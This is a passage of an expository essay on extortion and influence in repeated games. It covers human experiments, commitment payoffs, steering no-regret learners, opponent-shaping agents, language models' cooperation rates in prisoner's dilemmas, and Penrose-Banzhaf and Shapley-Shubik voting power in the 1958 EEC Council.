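The German students may have understood that they would earn more by cooperating and refused anyway. More than half of them said in a questionnaire that a concern for equality had affected their decisions. Hilbe and colleagues also argue that a lack of time to learn can't explain why the generous programs got more cooperation, since all the strategies were equally complex and offered comparable incentives. Their data support a stronger version of this argument. Cooperating ten percentage points more often gained a student about 1.1 cents per round against strong extortion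 and only 0.6 cents against strong generosity, yet the students cooperated more than twice as often with the generous program.

McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*. Using data on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, they found that selfish learning, in which people adopt only changes that raise their own payoff, could not explain how players behaved when earning more meant accepting a less fair result.

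The students cooperated 81 percent of the time after the program cooperated and 22 percent of the time after it defected, and these rates were broadly similar for all four programs. An extortionate program defects more often, so a person who answers each move in kind will cooperate with it less. The students could therefore have cooperated less with extortionate programs without deliberately punishing extortion.

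To check how much of the result this habit could explain, suppose a student cooperates four times in five after the program cooperates and once in five after it defects, whichever program she faces. Over a long game, she would cooperate in 30 percent of rounds with the strongly extortionate program and 63 percent with the strongly generous one, and the programs would average 19.8 and 23.6 cents. In the experiment, the cooperation rates were 30 and 70 percent, and the programs averaged 19.2 and 23.7 cents.

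This is only an illustration, because the rule comes from the data it is meant to explain, and the overall rates don't show that some students always cooperated and others never did. But generosity could have earned more than extortion even if no student had noticed that the game was unfair.

Such a habit can also hinder learning. After a round of mutual defection, the strongly extortionate program always defects again. A student who cooperates in that round gets nothing instead of 10 cents. Any reward comes a round later, when the program cooperates with probability 7/13. If she gives up after the first bad round, she never finds out that cooperating pays. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is why 500 rounds did not help the students who didn't know about the program. Those who did know were more willing to cooperate after it had defected, which gave them more chances to discover that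 cooperating paid.

So both deliberate punishment and failure to learn may explain why people refused to cooperate. The Chinese results suggest that refusal depended partly on whom people thought they were facing, and that those who disregarded this still needed time to find the profitable strategy. We can't tell from either experiment how many people refused knowing that it would lower their own payoff. To find out, researchers would have to explain the program's strategy to the players and see who still defected.

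Refusing to cooperate also cost students little. A student who defected in all 60 rounds against the strongly extortionate program would have earned €6, and one who always cooperated could have expected a little over €11. Every student also received €10 for turning up. Someone might well give up €5 to avoid being exploited but accept an equally unfair split of a month's wages.

The German groups were small, with 14 to 16 students for each program, but the difference in cooperation was large. The 60-round games in China produced the same ranking of the two strategies when students didn't know they faced a program. It therefore seems fairly safe to conclude that people often refuse to give in when games are short and anonymous and little money is at stake. The experiments don't establish how often people would refuse when they have more to lose by it.

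### Extortioners who can change their minds

Refusing could not change how any of these programs behaved, but it might influence a human extortioner. *Outlearning extortioners* (Chen and Fu, 2023), a theoretical paper, describes "unbending" strategies that make extortion unprofitable. An extortioner who wants the highest payoff will eventually offer a fair split to an opponent who uses one. Whether a costly refusal is a mistake therefore depends on whether the opponent might adapt.

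Human extortioners don't always give in. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (Becks and Milinski, 2019) reports an experiment in which volunteers played one another. In some games, the researchers publicly offered one randomly chosen player a bonus for finishing ahead, and in others they offered it to nobody (Milinski, 2021, *Extortion*). Players tended towards generous strategies when there was no bonus, but players chosen for it often extorted, and kept doing so when their partners occasionally defected in protest. The partners mostly gave in. The bonus changed what the chosen player wanted by making it worth money in itself to beat the partner, so the partner's refusal was a less effective threat.

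### Giving one player a stronger position

*Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016) reports an experiment that instead changed the actions available to the players. One central player played a separate prisoner's dilemma with each of two partners for 60 rounds, with the same payoffs as in the 2014 experiment. In some groups, a third partner waited, earning nothing, and after every ten rounds the central player could swap one of the active partners for the waiting one. All 167 participants were students, and they played only against one another.

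The researchers counted a central player as an extortioner if she cooperated at least 10 percent less than her partners and her more cooperative partner still earned more than her less cooperative one. Payoffs are in cents per game played, so they exclude rounds a partner spent waiting.

| | Central player could not replace partners | Central player could replace partners |
|---|---|---|
| **Groups** | 17 | 29 |
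| **Central players who extorted** | 1 | 13 |
| **Central players' cooperation rate** | 39% | 45% |
| **Partners' cooperation rate** | 42% | 55% |
| **Central players' average** | 20.7 | 24.3 |
| **Partners' average** | 18.8 | 19.4 |

When the central player couldn't replace partners, a partner could guarantee herself at least 10 cents a round by defecting. The power to replace partners lowered that guarantee to zero, because a partner might be sent to wait. The central player still couldn't force anyone to cooperate, but she could make refusal much more costly. Central players replaced 51 percent of partners who cooperated in half of their rounds or fewer, and 17 percent of those who cooperated more. Only a few partners resisted extortioners, who usually replaced them soon.

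Among the central players with this power, extortioners averaged 27.1 cents and the others 22.1, though full mutual cooperation would have brought the extortioners 30. The extortioners' partners averaged 16.1 cents, six cents less than the other partners. Extortioners cooperated in 37 percent of rounds and their partners in 59 percent, whereas in the other groups both sides cooperated in 52 percent. Players chose whether to extort, so those who did may have differed from the others in other ways. The effect of the replacement power is better established because the researchers controlled who had it.

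Milinski infers from this and similar experiments that about 40 percent of people might extort others if they had the chance. That goes well beyond the evidence. Thirteen players out of 29 is compatible with a true rate of about 28 to 62 percent, even among similar students, and behavior in a game for small sums may not predict well how an employer treats staff.

### Whether extortion can be part of an equilibrium

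A player's success at extortion may also depend on what others can observe about her. An experiment with 112 students at the University of Trento in Italy used a two-player game in which only the second player could gain by cooperating less than fully. Mutual cooperation gave the second player 4 points a round. The first player did best to cooperate as long as the second cooperated at least a quarter of the time. Players changed partners every round, and each first player saw some information about her new partner's record before choosing.

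In one version, the first player saw how often the second player had cooperated in all earlier rounds. First players could then refuse anyone who cooperated less than, say, three quarters of the time, and a second player would do best to cooperate exactly that often. This is a Nash equilibrium in which the second player gets more than 4 points. In the other version, the first player saw only the second player's last move. A patient second player does best to always cooperate if she punishes every defection, but can always defect if she forgives every one. The researchers proved that no equilibrium in this version gives the second player more than 4 points.

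When the whole record was visible, 10 of the 29 second players averaged more than 4 points, and 17 did so in a later part where everyone submitted a plan for a computer to carry out. None of the first players whose behaviour the researchers could classify insisted on full cooperation. When only the last move was visible, none of the 27 second players averaged more than 4 points in either part. Nearly two thirds of them cooperated less than fully but often enough to count as extortioners by the researchers' definition. This definition includes even someone who defects once in twenty rounds, so some of these players may have been experimenting or making mistakes.

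## Agents that learn from and shape one another

An extortioner profits only if her opponent believes that she won't change her strategy. The value of being unable to change is easier to see in a game that Ada and Ben play once:

| | Ben goes left | Ben goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada goes up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Ada goes down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Going up earns Ada one point more than going down, whatever Ben does, so she goes up. Ben can work this out and goes left, and both get 1. This is the only Nash equilibrium. Now suppose Ada binds herself to going down, and Ben sees this before he chooses. He goes right, and Ada gets 2 instead of 1, because giving up her better action changed his choice.

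She can do better still by committing to a mix. If she goes up with probability $p$, Ben expects $p$ from going left and $1-p$ from going right. He therefore goes right as long as $p<\tfrac12$, and Ada gets

$$3p+2(1-p)=2+p.$$

She can bring her payoff as close to 2.5 as she likes by choosing $p$ just below one half. That limit, 2.5, is her *commitment payoff*, or Stackelberg value. Ben then gets about 0.5, half his equilibrium payoff.

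Von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, show that a player who can commit to a mixed strategy, which sets the probability of each action, gets at least as much as in any Nash equilibrium of the game with simultaneous choices. In matching pennies, for example, Ada loses nothing on average if she announces that she will toss a fair coin, but she would lose a penny if she announced heads or tails.

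All this assumes that Ben is still free to respond. If he binds himself to going left at the same moment that Ada binds herself to going down, both get nothing. The danger is greater in Chicken, where each driver has something to gain by committing:

| | Ben swerves | Ben drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada swerves** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **Ada drives straight** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

If only Ada throws away her steering wheel, Ben swerves and she gets 4. If both throw theirs away, which the rules allow, they crash and get 0, although either could have guaranteed 2 by swerving. Each driver was relying on the other to swerve, which was no longer possible without a steering wheel.

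Suppose that both drivers swerve if neither commits. Deciding whether to commit is then a game of Chicken with the same payoffs. If Ben commits with probability $c$, Ada's expected payoff is $4(1-c)$ if she commits and $3(1-c)+2c$ if she waits, so she should commit only if $c$ is below one third. The ability to commit therefore helps a driver most when the opponent lacks it or is slower to use it.

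### Playing against someone who learns

If Ben learns from experience, Ada can play the same mix long enough for him to adapt to it, instead of announcing a commitment.

A common standard for learning is *regret*, the difference between what a player earned and what he would have earned by repeating the best single action throughout. Suppose Ada goes down in 600 of 1,000 rounds of the first game. Going right every time would have earned Ben 600 points, and going left would have earned him 400. If he actually earned 570, his regret is 30. In general, if Ada's actions are $a_1,\dots,a_T$ and Ben's are $b_1,\dots,b_T$, his regret is

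$$R_T=\max_b\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_B(a_t,b)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_B(a_t,b_t).$$

Ben is a *no-regret learner* if his expected regret per round shrinks to zero as the game gets longer, whatever Ada does. Several simple rules achieve this. In one, Ben gives each action a weight that grows with the points it would have earned so far, then picks each action with probability proportional to its weight. Any no-regret rule guarantees Ben at least his security level in the long run, even if Ada is trying to hurt him.

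A no-regret learner can still be led. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that a player who plans ahead can get an average payoff as close as she likes to her commitment payoff against any such learner, if the game is long enough. They assume that the learner has no redundant action, meaning one that some mix of his other actions always matches or beats.

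In the proof, Ada repeats a mix slightly on the safe side of her best commitment. Suppose she goes up 45 percent of the time. Going right is then worth 0.55 to Ben and going left 0.45, so each round he goes left adds 0.1 to his expected regret. If that regret is at most 1,000 after a million rounds, he went left in at most 10,000 of them. Ada gets 2.45 on average when he goes right and 0.45 when he goes left, so she averages at least 2.43.

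If she gets greedy and goes up 49.9 percent of the time, Ben's two actions are worth almost the same to him. The same amount of regret would then allow him to go left in half the rounds, which lowers her guarantee to about 1.5.

Ben would do better if he could always go left and convince Ada that he would never stop. Her best reply would then be to go up, and he would get 1 instead of about 0.55. But because Ben learns, Ada is the one who can commit.

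### Getting more than the commitment payoff

Many popular learning rules are *mean-based*, meaning that they nearly always choose the action with the best total so far. Deng and colleagues found a game in which Ada can beat her commitment payoff against any such learner. Here it is with a convenient number, 0.1, in place of their very small one:

| | Ben goes left | Ben stays in the middle | Ben goes right |
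|---|---|---|---|
| **Ada goes up** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Ada goes down** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

Ada can gain only when Ben goes right, and then only if she goes down more than half the time. But if she commits to that, Ben prefers the middle, so her commitment payoff is 0.

In the next example, she goes up for 500 rounds and then down for 500. The table tracks the total each of Ben's actions would have earned him.

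| After round | Left | Middle | Right | Ben's choice in the next rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **500** | 50 | −500 | 0 | left |
| **550** | 0 | −450 | 0 | right |
| **1,000** | −450 | 0 | 0 | |

Ben goes left for the first 550 rounds, and Ada gets nothing. He goes right for the remaining 450 because right then has the highest total, and the middle starts too far behind to catch up. Ada gets 2 points in each of these rounds, so she averages 0.9 over the whole game. If 0.1 were replaced with a smaller number, Ben would switch sooner and her average would be closer to 1.

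Ben has no regret, because no single action played in every round would have earned him more. He gained 50 points in the first half, lost them in the next 50 rounds, and earned zero in each round after that, finishing with zero. Yet playing the middle instead in the 450 rounds when he went right would have earned him 450 points in those rounds.

A stricter standard, *swap regret*, detects this mistake. For each action Ben chose, it measures how much better he would have done by playing another action in the rounds when he chose it. Deng and colleagues prove that Ada can't average more than her commitment payoff against a learner whose swap regret per round shrinks to zero. In the rounds when he goes right, going right must be close to his best reply to the mix she played in those rounds, and the same holds for his other actions. Each group of rounds is then like a commitment to which he has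 responded well, so none can bring her more than the best commitment would.

This also protects any no-regret learner with only two actions, because he then has no swap regret either. Ada therefore can't average more than 2.5 in the game that opened this section, however she varies her play. In a constant-sum game, ordinary no-regret learning is enough to limit her to her commitment payoff, which is her value under von Neumann's theorem.

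Ada has an advantage over a mean-based learner because she can predict his next choice from a few running totals, and each of her moves changes those totals. Deng and colleagues describe her task as choosing a path through the space of possible totals, but they leave open how to compute the best path.

### What the planner has to know

To follow any of these plans, Ada must know what Ben wants. Suppose that in the first game she isn't sure whether he gets 1 or only 0.5 when she goes down and he goes right. If he gets 1, he goes right as long as she goes up less than half the time, but if he gets 0.5, he goes right only if she goes up less than a third of the time. If she assumes he gets 1 and goes up 45 percent of the time, but he gets only 0.5, he will learn to go left.

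Ada could experiment to find out what Ben wants, but his choices may mislead her. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, prove that no method of steering works against every no-regret learner when the learner's payoffs are unknown. They construct two games that differ only in those payoffs and show that, whatever method Ada uses, some no-regret learner will keep her below her commitment payoff by a fixed amount per round in one of the two. A no-regret learner is allowed some regret, as long as it is small relative to the length of the game, so Ben can depart from his best choices often enough to hide what he wants.

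Ada can succeed if she knows more about how he learns. Zhang and colleagues show that a rough estimate of his payoffs is enough, provided that the share of the game she spends obtaining it shrinks toward zero as the game gets longer. She then chooses a mix that would still draw the reply she wants if her estimate were somewhat off. In the example, going up slightly less than a third of the time works in both cases, and earns her at most about 0.17 points less per round than her best mix. Zhang and colleagues also show how to get such an estimate from a learner who has two actions and whose every adjustment raises his payoff, and from another type of learner whose step sizes and updating formula Ada knows.

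A learner that is hard to exploit can still let another agent quickly find the best strategy to commit to against it. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) describes a game with $M$ actions in which finding that strategy takes a number of rounds polynomial in $M$ against a learner with no swap regret, but exponential in $M$ against some mean-based learners.

A planner can also have less control when there are more learners. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners in which the planner averages strictly less than her commitment payoff. That payoff is calculated on the assumption that the learners will settle on a Nash equilibrium between themselves, but no-regret learners may instead settle into patterns in which their choices are correlated. The planner can still guarantee a lower payoff, calculated to allow for such patterns.

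### Taking the other's next step into account

So far only Ada has planned. In research on *opponent shaping*, programs learn while trying to influence how others learn, and some of those others may be doing the same.

Many programs learn by *gradient ascent*. They work out which small change to their strategy would raise their payoff most if everyone else stayed the same, and make that change. In 2018, Jakob Foerster and co-authors introduced LOLA ("learning with opponent-learning awareness"). A LOLA agent assumes that its opponent is about to take an ordinary learning step, and takes that step into account when choosing its own change.

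We can do this by hand for the first game. Let $p$ be the probability that Ada goes up and $q$ the probability that Ben goes left. Their expected payoffs are

$$u_A=2+p-2q,\qquad u_B=1-p-q+2pq.$$

1. An ordinary learner in Ada's place sees that $u_A$ rises by 1 for each unit of $p$, so she moves towards always going up.
2. Ben's payoff changes by $2p-1$ for each unit of $q$. If $\eta$ is the size of his learning steps, his next step changes $q$ by $\eta(2p-1)$.
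3. A LOLA agent puts that step into her own payoff, which becomes $2+p-2\big(q+\eta(2p-1)\big)$.
4. This changes by $1-4\eta$ for each unit of $p$. If $\eta$ is larger than one quarter, she therefore moves towards going down.

Ben responds by moving right. Once he always goes right, his next step can't take him any further, so Ada's only remaining incentive is her direct gain from going up. She moves back towards up until he would begin to turn left, and ends up close to $p=\tfrac12$, the mix she would have chosen as a commitment. Ben couldn't gain in the same way by using the same learning method, because Ada's ordinary learning step is towards going up whatever he does.

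LOLA needs access to the other agent's parameters (its internal settings) and has to calculate how that agent's learning step depends on LOLA's own parameters. Later methods avoid this by treating the other agent's learning as part of the environment. M-FOS (2022) plays a long series of games against a learner and picks a new strategy for each game to maximise its total reward across the series. Shaper (2024) uses a single program that keeps a memory of all earlier games in the series, and improves that program by trying random variations.

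*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) also uses one program with a long memory, but trains it by gradient ascent. Its method, COALA-PG, accounts for the fact that a learner typically plays a batch of games in parallel, say sixteen, and then makes one adjustment based on all of them. A move in one game has only a small effect on that adjustment, but the adjustment affects all sixteen of the next games. Meulemans and colleagues found that M-FOS gives too much weight to the current game, and so tends to miss the benefits of shaping.

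### Two shapers in the prisoner's dilemma

Meulemans and colleagues tested when shaping leads to cooperation. In each round of their repeated prisoner's dilemma, both players get 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other loses 1. They first used strategies that depend only on the previous round, so they could calculate the effect of every change exactly. *Naive* agents adjusted their strategies as if the other player's strategy would stay the same, while *learning-aware* agents took the other's learning into account.

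The learning-aware agents, even if they started out always defecting, came to extort naive agents much as Press and Dyson described. The naive agents learned to cooperate on unfair terms because that raised their own payoffs.

Two agents that had learned to extort then played and learned against each other. Both became cooperative because each faced an opponent whose strategy rewarded cooperation.

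In a third test, every agent in a group trained against all the others. Groups that contained both naive and learning-aware agents reached stable cooperation, but groups of only learning-aware agents remained in mutual defection. Meulemans and colleagues explain that an agent must see others learn before it can discover that its own behaviour changes theirs. Playing naive agents moves it from defection towards extortion, and playing other learning-aware agents moves it from extortion towards cooperation.

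They offer the same explanation for LOLA's success. A LOLA agent models its opponent as a naive learner that starts from the opponent's current strategy. If it looks only a few steps ahead, the modeled opponent stays close to the real one, and two LOLA agents learn to cooperate. If it looks many steps ahead, it plans for a far more pliable opponent than the one it faces. Both agents then try to extort each other, and both do badly. They took a strategy that LOLA had learned with 20 steps of look-ahead and tested it against a new naive learner. The strategy extorted the learner, which confirmed that it did not simply always defect. As in Chicken, each agent's plan would have worked if the other had been free to give way.

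Exact calculations are possible only in very simple games, so the researchers also trained neural networks by trial and error. The agents played series of 20 games, each ten rounds long. Naive and learning-aware agents had the same kind of network, but the naive ones remembered only the current game and adjusted their strategies after each batch of games. The learning-aware ones remembered the whole series, and their networks stayed fixed until it ended. They could still react to what they remembered, but the naive agent could not retrain them during the series, so in this respect learning more slowly works like a commitment.

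The results matched the calculations. When trained only against naive agents, COALA-PG agents first drew them into cooperating by defecting little, then exploited them towards the end of the series. In the mixed test, four learning-aware agents trained together, and each met a naive opponent three quarters of the time. They learned to cooperate with one another and to extort the naive agents, without being told which kind they were facing. Cooperation failed when the researchers removed the naive agents or replaced COALA-PG with M-FOS.

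They repeated the comparison in a video game called CleanUp-lite. Two players move around a 20-cell grid with an orchard on one side and a river on the other. Only apples earn points, and they grow more slowly as dirt builds up in the river, so each player wants the other to clean it. A player can also "zap" the other, which usually freezes the other player for five steps.

Learning-aware agents got naive agents to zap less and to clean more than the learning-aware agents did. The naive agents still earned more than they did against agents trained with the other methods, because the river was cleaner and more apples grew. When learning-aware agents played each other after mixed training, they zapped less and divided the cleaning more evenly than agents trained with the other methods.

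These games are small, and the neural-network results come from five training runs per method. Still, the results suggest that an agent that can steer a weaker learner may largely lose that ability against an equal. The terms become fairer because neither agent can keep making the other adapt. But equal ability alone didn't produce cooperation, since agents trained only with equals kept defecting.

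### An outsider who can pay

A player can change another's incentives only through her own moves, which also affect her own score. An outside mediator who can add to the players' payoffs has a more direct method. Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*, illustrate the problem with the Stag Hunt, in which two players each choose to hunt or to gather:

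| | Ben hunts | Ben gathers |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada hunts** | 5, 5 | 0, 4 |
| **Ada gathers** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

It is a Nash equilibrium for both players to hunt, and also for both to gather. If Ben hunts with probability $h$, Ada's expected payoff is $5h$ from hunting and $4h+2(1-h)$ from gathering, so hunting is better for her only if $h$ is above two thirds. Players who start out too wary of each other therefore learn to gather, although both would do better if they both hunted.

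A mediator could promise 2.1 points to anyone who hunts alone. If Ben hunts, Ada then gets 5 from hunting and 4 from gathering. If he gathers, she gets 2.1 from hunting and 2 from gathering, so hunting is better for her in both cases. The mediator pays only until both have learned to hunt, and can then withdraw the promise, because neither gains by going back to gathering alone. A promise of less than 2 would not move a pair who both always gather, so the mediator needs enough money to make each payment large enough, even if the total turns out to be small.

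The total a mediator has to pay depends on whether the players would maintain the target outcome without payments. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who expects the other to cooperate gains 2 by defecting. If the players respond only to the current round's payoffs, the mediator has to pay each of them at least 2 in every round to keep both cooperating, and they will defect again when the payments stop.

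Huang and colleagues assume that the mediator knows the game completely and can see the players' current strategies. The payments have an upper limit and can't be negative. The mediator doesn't know exactly how the players learn, but it has a finite list of possible learning rules that includes the true one, and it can simulate each one. The players' next strategies must depend only on their current strategies and the rewards, including the payments.

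The mediator gets only one attempt with the real players, but it can learn from their reactions which rule they follow. Huang and colleagues therefore look for a plan whose payments depend on everything the mediator has seen so far. They choose the plan that does best on average over the listed rules, counting both how close the players end up to the target and how much the mediator pays. If the list is long, they use a simpler method that first explores and then exploits what it has learned.

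Huang and colleagues credit a 2023 paper by Zhang and co-authors (not Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar) with introducing this problem. That paper studies no-regret learners, who may even know the mediator's plan and try to frustrate it. The mediator, they say, aims to bring the players' average behaviour to a chosen Nash equilibrium while the payments per round shrink to zero. If the equilibrium requires players to randomize, the mediator must also be able to give them advice.

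A mediator who meets these conditions can steer the players, since she can choose among several targets. But she isn't on equal terms with them, because she has money to spend, knows their payoffs and usually has no payoff of her own that they could threaten.

### Language models in repeated games

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can also play repeated games if each request describes the rules and the moves so far. How much another player can influence such a model depends on how the model responds to that player's moves.

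Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Most games lasted ten rounds, and each request stated the number of rounds. In games about cooperation, including several prisoner's dilemmas, he measured how often each model cooperated after its opponent had cooperated and after its opponent had defected. These are the results for six of the models:

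| Model | Cooperated after cooperation | Cooperated after defection | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 92.8% | 4.5% | 88.3 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 83.6% | 0.3% | 83.3 |
| **GPT-4.1** | 72.2% | 1.5% | 70.7 |
| **GPT-5 Mini** | 10.5% | 2.8% | 7.7 |
| **GPT-5 Nano** | 2.1% | 1.0% | 1.1 |
| **LLaMA 3.3 70B** | 14.3% | 22.2% | −7.9 |

Claude Opus 4.6 responded more sharply than the German students who played against Hilbe's programs, whose rates were 81 and 22 percent. GPT-5 Nano hardly responded.

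If these rates held in every round of a game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an opponent of Claude Opus 4.6 would average 2.78 points by always cooperating and 1.18 by always defecting. Against GPT-5 Nano, the same strategies would average 0.06 and 1.04. An opponent can therefore get Claude Opus 4.6 to cooperate by cooperating, but has almost no way to get GPT-5 Nano to do so.

The differences probably overstate the effect of a single move, because an opponent who has just defected has often defected before, and the models could see the whole record. Nine of the most advanced models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4.1, played only against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, once for each combination of game and opponent. The other sixteen also played one another, so the models' rates come from different mixes of opponents. Affonso also reports inconsistent trial counts, with 54,560 in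 one part of the study and about 3,300 in the other, but 51,906 in total.

A response to past moves isn't the same as an attempt to shape future ones, but the length of the game offers some evidence about whether models look ahead. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven prisoner's dilemma tournaments with small models that now count as old. The models played each other and ten traditional strategies in most of the tournaments, and the researchers told them how likely the match was to end after each round. In three of the tournaments, the models cooperated at these rates:

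| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| **25%** | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| **75%** | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Suppose an opponent will punish one defection by defecting for the rest of the match. If the match has a 25 percent chance of ending after each round, cooperating throughout earns an expected 12 points and defecting throughout earns 8. At 75 percent, cooperating earns 4 and defecting 5.33, so the threat no longer deters defection. Gemini's cooperation collapsed in the 75 percent condition. GPT-4o mini instead cooperated more, and selection eliminated it from the tournament by the third of five phases. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once, so the exact rates could differ in another run.

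Affonso found a similar contrast in games with a known last round, after which nobody can punish a defection. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 86.9 percent of first rounds and in more than half of ninth rounds, but never in the tenth and last. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 56.9 percent of tenth rounds. Affonso suggests that Claude may treat cooperation as an end in itself, though he allows that it may not reason backwards from the last round. It may also have kept reciprocating, since some of the fixed strategies it faced were still cooperating when the game ended.

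## Votes and decisiveness: the European Council of Ministers of 1958

A voter can only say yes or no, and a fixed rule turns everyone's answers into a decision. We can therefore list every combination of answers and count how often changing one voter's answer would change the decision.

The European Economic Community, a forerunner of the European Union, started in 1958 with six member states. Their governments made decisions in the Council of Ministers, where Germany, France and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. To adopt a proposal from the European Commission, the Community's executive body, the Council needed 12 of the 17 votes.

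A member is *decisive* if changing its vote alone would change the result. The five members other than Germany can divide into yes and no in $2^5=32$ ways. Germany is decisive when those voting yes have between 8 and 11 votes, because the proposal then fails without Germany's four votes and passes with them. There are ten such cases:

| Other members voting yes | Their votes | Cases |
|---|---|---|
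| **France and Italy, with or without Luxembourg** | 8 or 9 | 2 |
| **France, Italy and one of Belgium and the Netherlands, with or without Luxembourg** | 10 or 11 | 4 |
| **One of France and Italy, plus both Belgium and the Netherlands, with or without Luxembourg** | 8 or 9 | 4 |

The same count holds for France and Italy. Belgium is decisive when the others cast 10 or 11 votes in favour, which requires two large states and the Netherlands, with or without Luxembourg. This gives six cases for Belgium, and the Netherlands also has six. Luxembourg would be decisive only if the others cast exactly 11 votes in favour, which is impossible because they all have even numbers of votes. Voting theorists call a member that is never decisive a *null player*.

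Belgium has half as many votes as Germany but is decisive 60 percent as often. The mismatch can be much larger. In *Voting Power*, Napel (2017) describes a council whose three members hold 48, 37 and 15 percent of the votes. If a simple majority decides, any two of them can pass a proposal, so all three are decisive equally often.

None of the six governments could force a decision alone. Germany had only four of the 12 votes needed to pass a proposal, and if it voted no, the other five governments still had 13. Counting the cases in which a government's vote changes the outcome, with the other members' votes held fixed, therefore measures its influence.

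Textbooks often use Luxembourg as an example of a null player, but *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) points out that this depends on which voting rule applied. When the Council acted without a Commission proposal, it needed the support of at least four states as well as 12 votes. If only the three large states voted yes, they had enough votes but were one state short, so Luxembourg's vote could decide the outcome. Under this rule, each large state is decisive in nine cases, Belgium and the Netherlands in seven each, and Luxembourg in one.

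### Two power indices

The *Penrose-Banzhaf index* is the share of cases in which a member is decisive. Let $v(S)$ be 1 if the members of a group $S$ can pass a proposal together, and 0 if they can't. With $n$ members, the index for member $i$ is

$$\beta_i=\frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}}\sum_{S\not\ni i}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

The sum covers every group that leaves out $i$, and the bracket is 1 when adding $i$ would turn a losing group into a winning one. The statistician Lionel Penrose proposed the measure in 1946, and the lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1965. The measure equals a member's chance of being decisive if every member votes independently by tossing a fair coin.

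Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published a different index in 1954. Imagine that the members declare their support one after another. The member whose votes first bring the total to 12 is *pivotal*. The *Shapley-Shubik index* is the share of all possible orders in which a member is pivotal:

$$\varphi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{s!\,(n-s-1)!}{n!}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big],$$

where $s$ is the number of members in $S$. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

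Six members can line up in 720 orders. Belgium is pivotal if the members before it are the Netherlands and two large states, which happens in 12 orders for each of the three pairs of large states. It is also pivotal if Luxembourg comes before it along with those three, which adds 24 orders for each pair. The total is $3\times12+3\times24=108$, so Belgium's index is $108/720=0.15$. A large state is pivotal in 168 orders.

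| | Votes | Penrose-Banzhaf | Shapley-Shubik |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Germany, France, Italy (each)** | 4 | 0.313 | 0.233 |
| **Belgium, the Netherlands (each)** | 2 | 0.188 | 0.150 |
| **Luxembourg** | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The Shapley-Shubik figures add up to 1, since every order has one pivotal member. The Penrose-Banzhaf figures add up to about 1.31, because several members can be decisive at once. For example, if only the three large states vote yes, any one of them could defeat the proposal by switching to no.

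The Council only counts votes, but the order in which members declare their support can still matter. Napel explains that the keenest members might do so first, so that the pivotal member is the least enthusiastic one whose support is still necessary. That member is well placed to ask for concessions. The same index also results if all members have the same probability of voting yes on a proposal, and that probability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Members then tend to vote alike, because some proposals are more popular than others.

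Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, treat the story about orders as only a way to picture the formula. In their view, the two indices concern different kinds of power. The Penrose-Banzhaf index measures influence over whether a proposal passes, while the Shapley-Shubik index estimates a member's share of a prize that the winners divide.

The difference shows up if Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg form a bloc. These three states already had close economic ties, and *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* calculates the effect of their taking a majority vote among themselves and then casting all five of their votes together. A proposal would then pass with the support of any three of the four voters (the bloc and the three large states), so the bloc would be decisive in three of the eight ways the large states could vote. Within the bloc, each member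 is decisive when the other two disagree, which is half the time. Belgium's Penrose-Banzhaf index is therefore $\tfrac12\times\tfrac38=0.1875$, the same as before, but its Shapley-Shubik index falls from 0.15 to 0.10. Belgium would lose no influence over policy by joining, but it could expect a third less of any money that the Council's majority shared out. Luxembourg would gain on both measures.

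### Decisiveness in large groups

Suppose that 101 people have one vote each and a simple majority decides. One of them is decisive only if the other 100 split evenly. If they all vote at random, the chance of this is

$$\binom{100}{50}\Big/2^{100}\approx 0.08.$$

For a large number of voters $n$, each voter's chance of being decisive is close to $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$, so it falls to a tenth when the number of voters grows a hundredfold. With about 10,000 voters, the chance is 0.8 percent.

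These figures depend heavily on the assumption that each person votes yes with probability 0.5. If each of the 101 people votes yes with probability 0.6 instead, the chance of an even split among the others drops from 8 percent to about 1 percent. The Shapley-Shubik index also gives each voter about 1 percent, because it divides a total of 1 equally among 101 equal voters.

Penrose used his result to argue that a delegate's power in an assembly should grow with the square root of the population the delegate represents. Suppose one state has four times as many citizens as another, and each state's delegate votes as the majority at home wants. A citizen of the larger state is half as likely to be decisive at home, so her delegate needs twice the power in the assembly to give her the same chance of being decisive overall. Napel reports that if people instead choose from a range of policies,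 and those in the same state tend to want similar things, the larger state's delegate should have about four times the power, measured by the Shapley-Shubik index.

### What a veto can do

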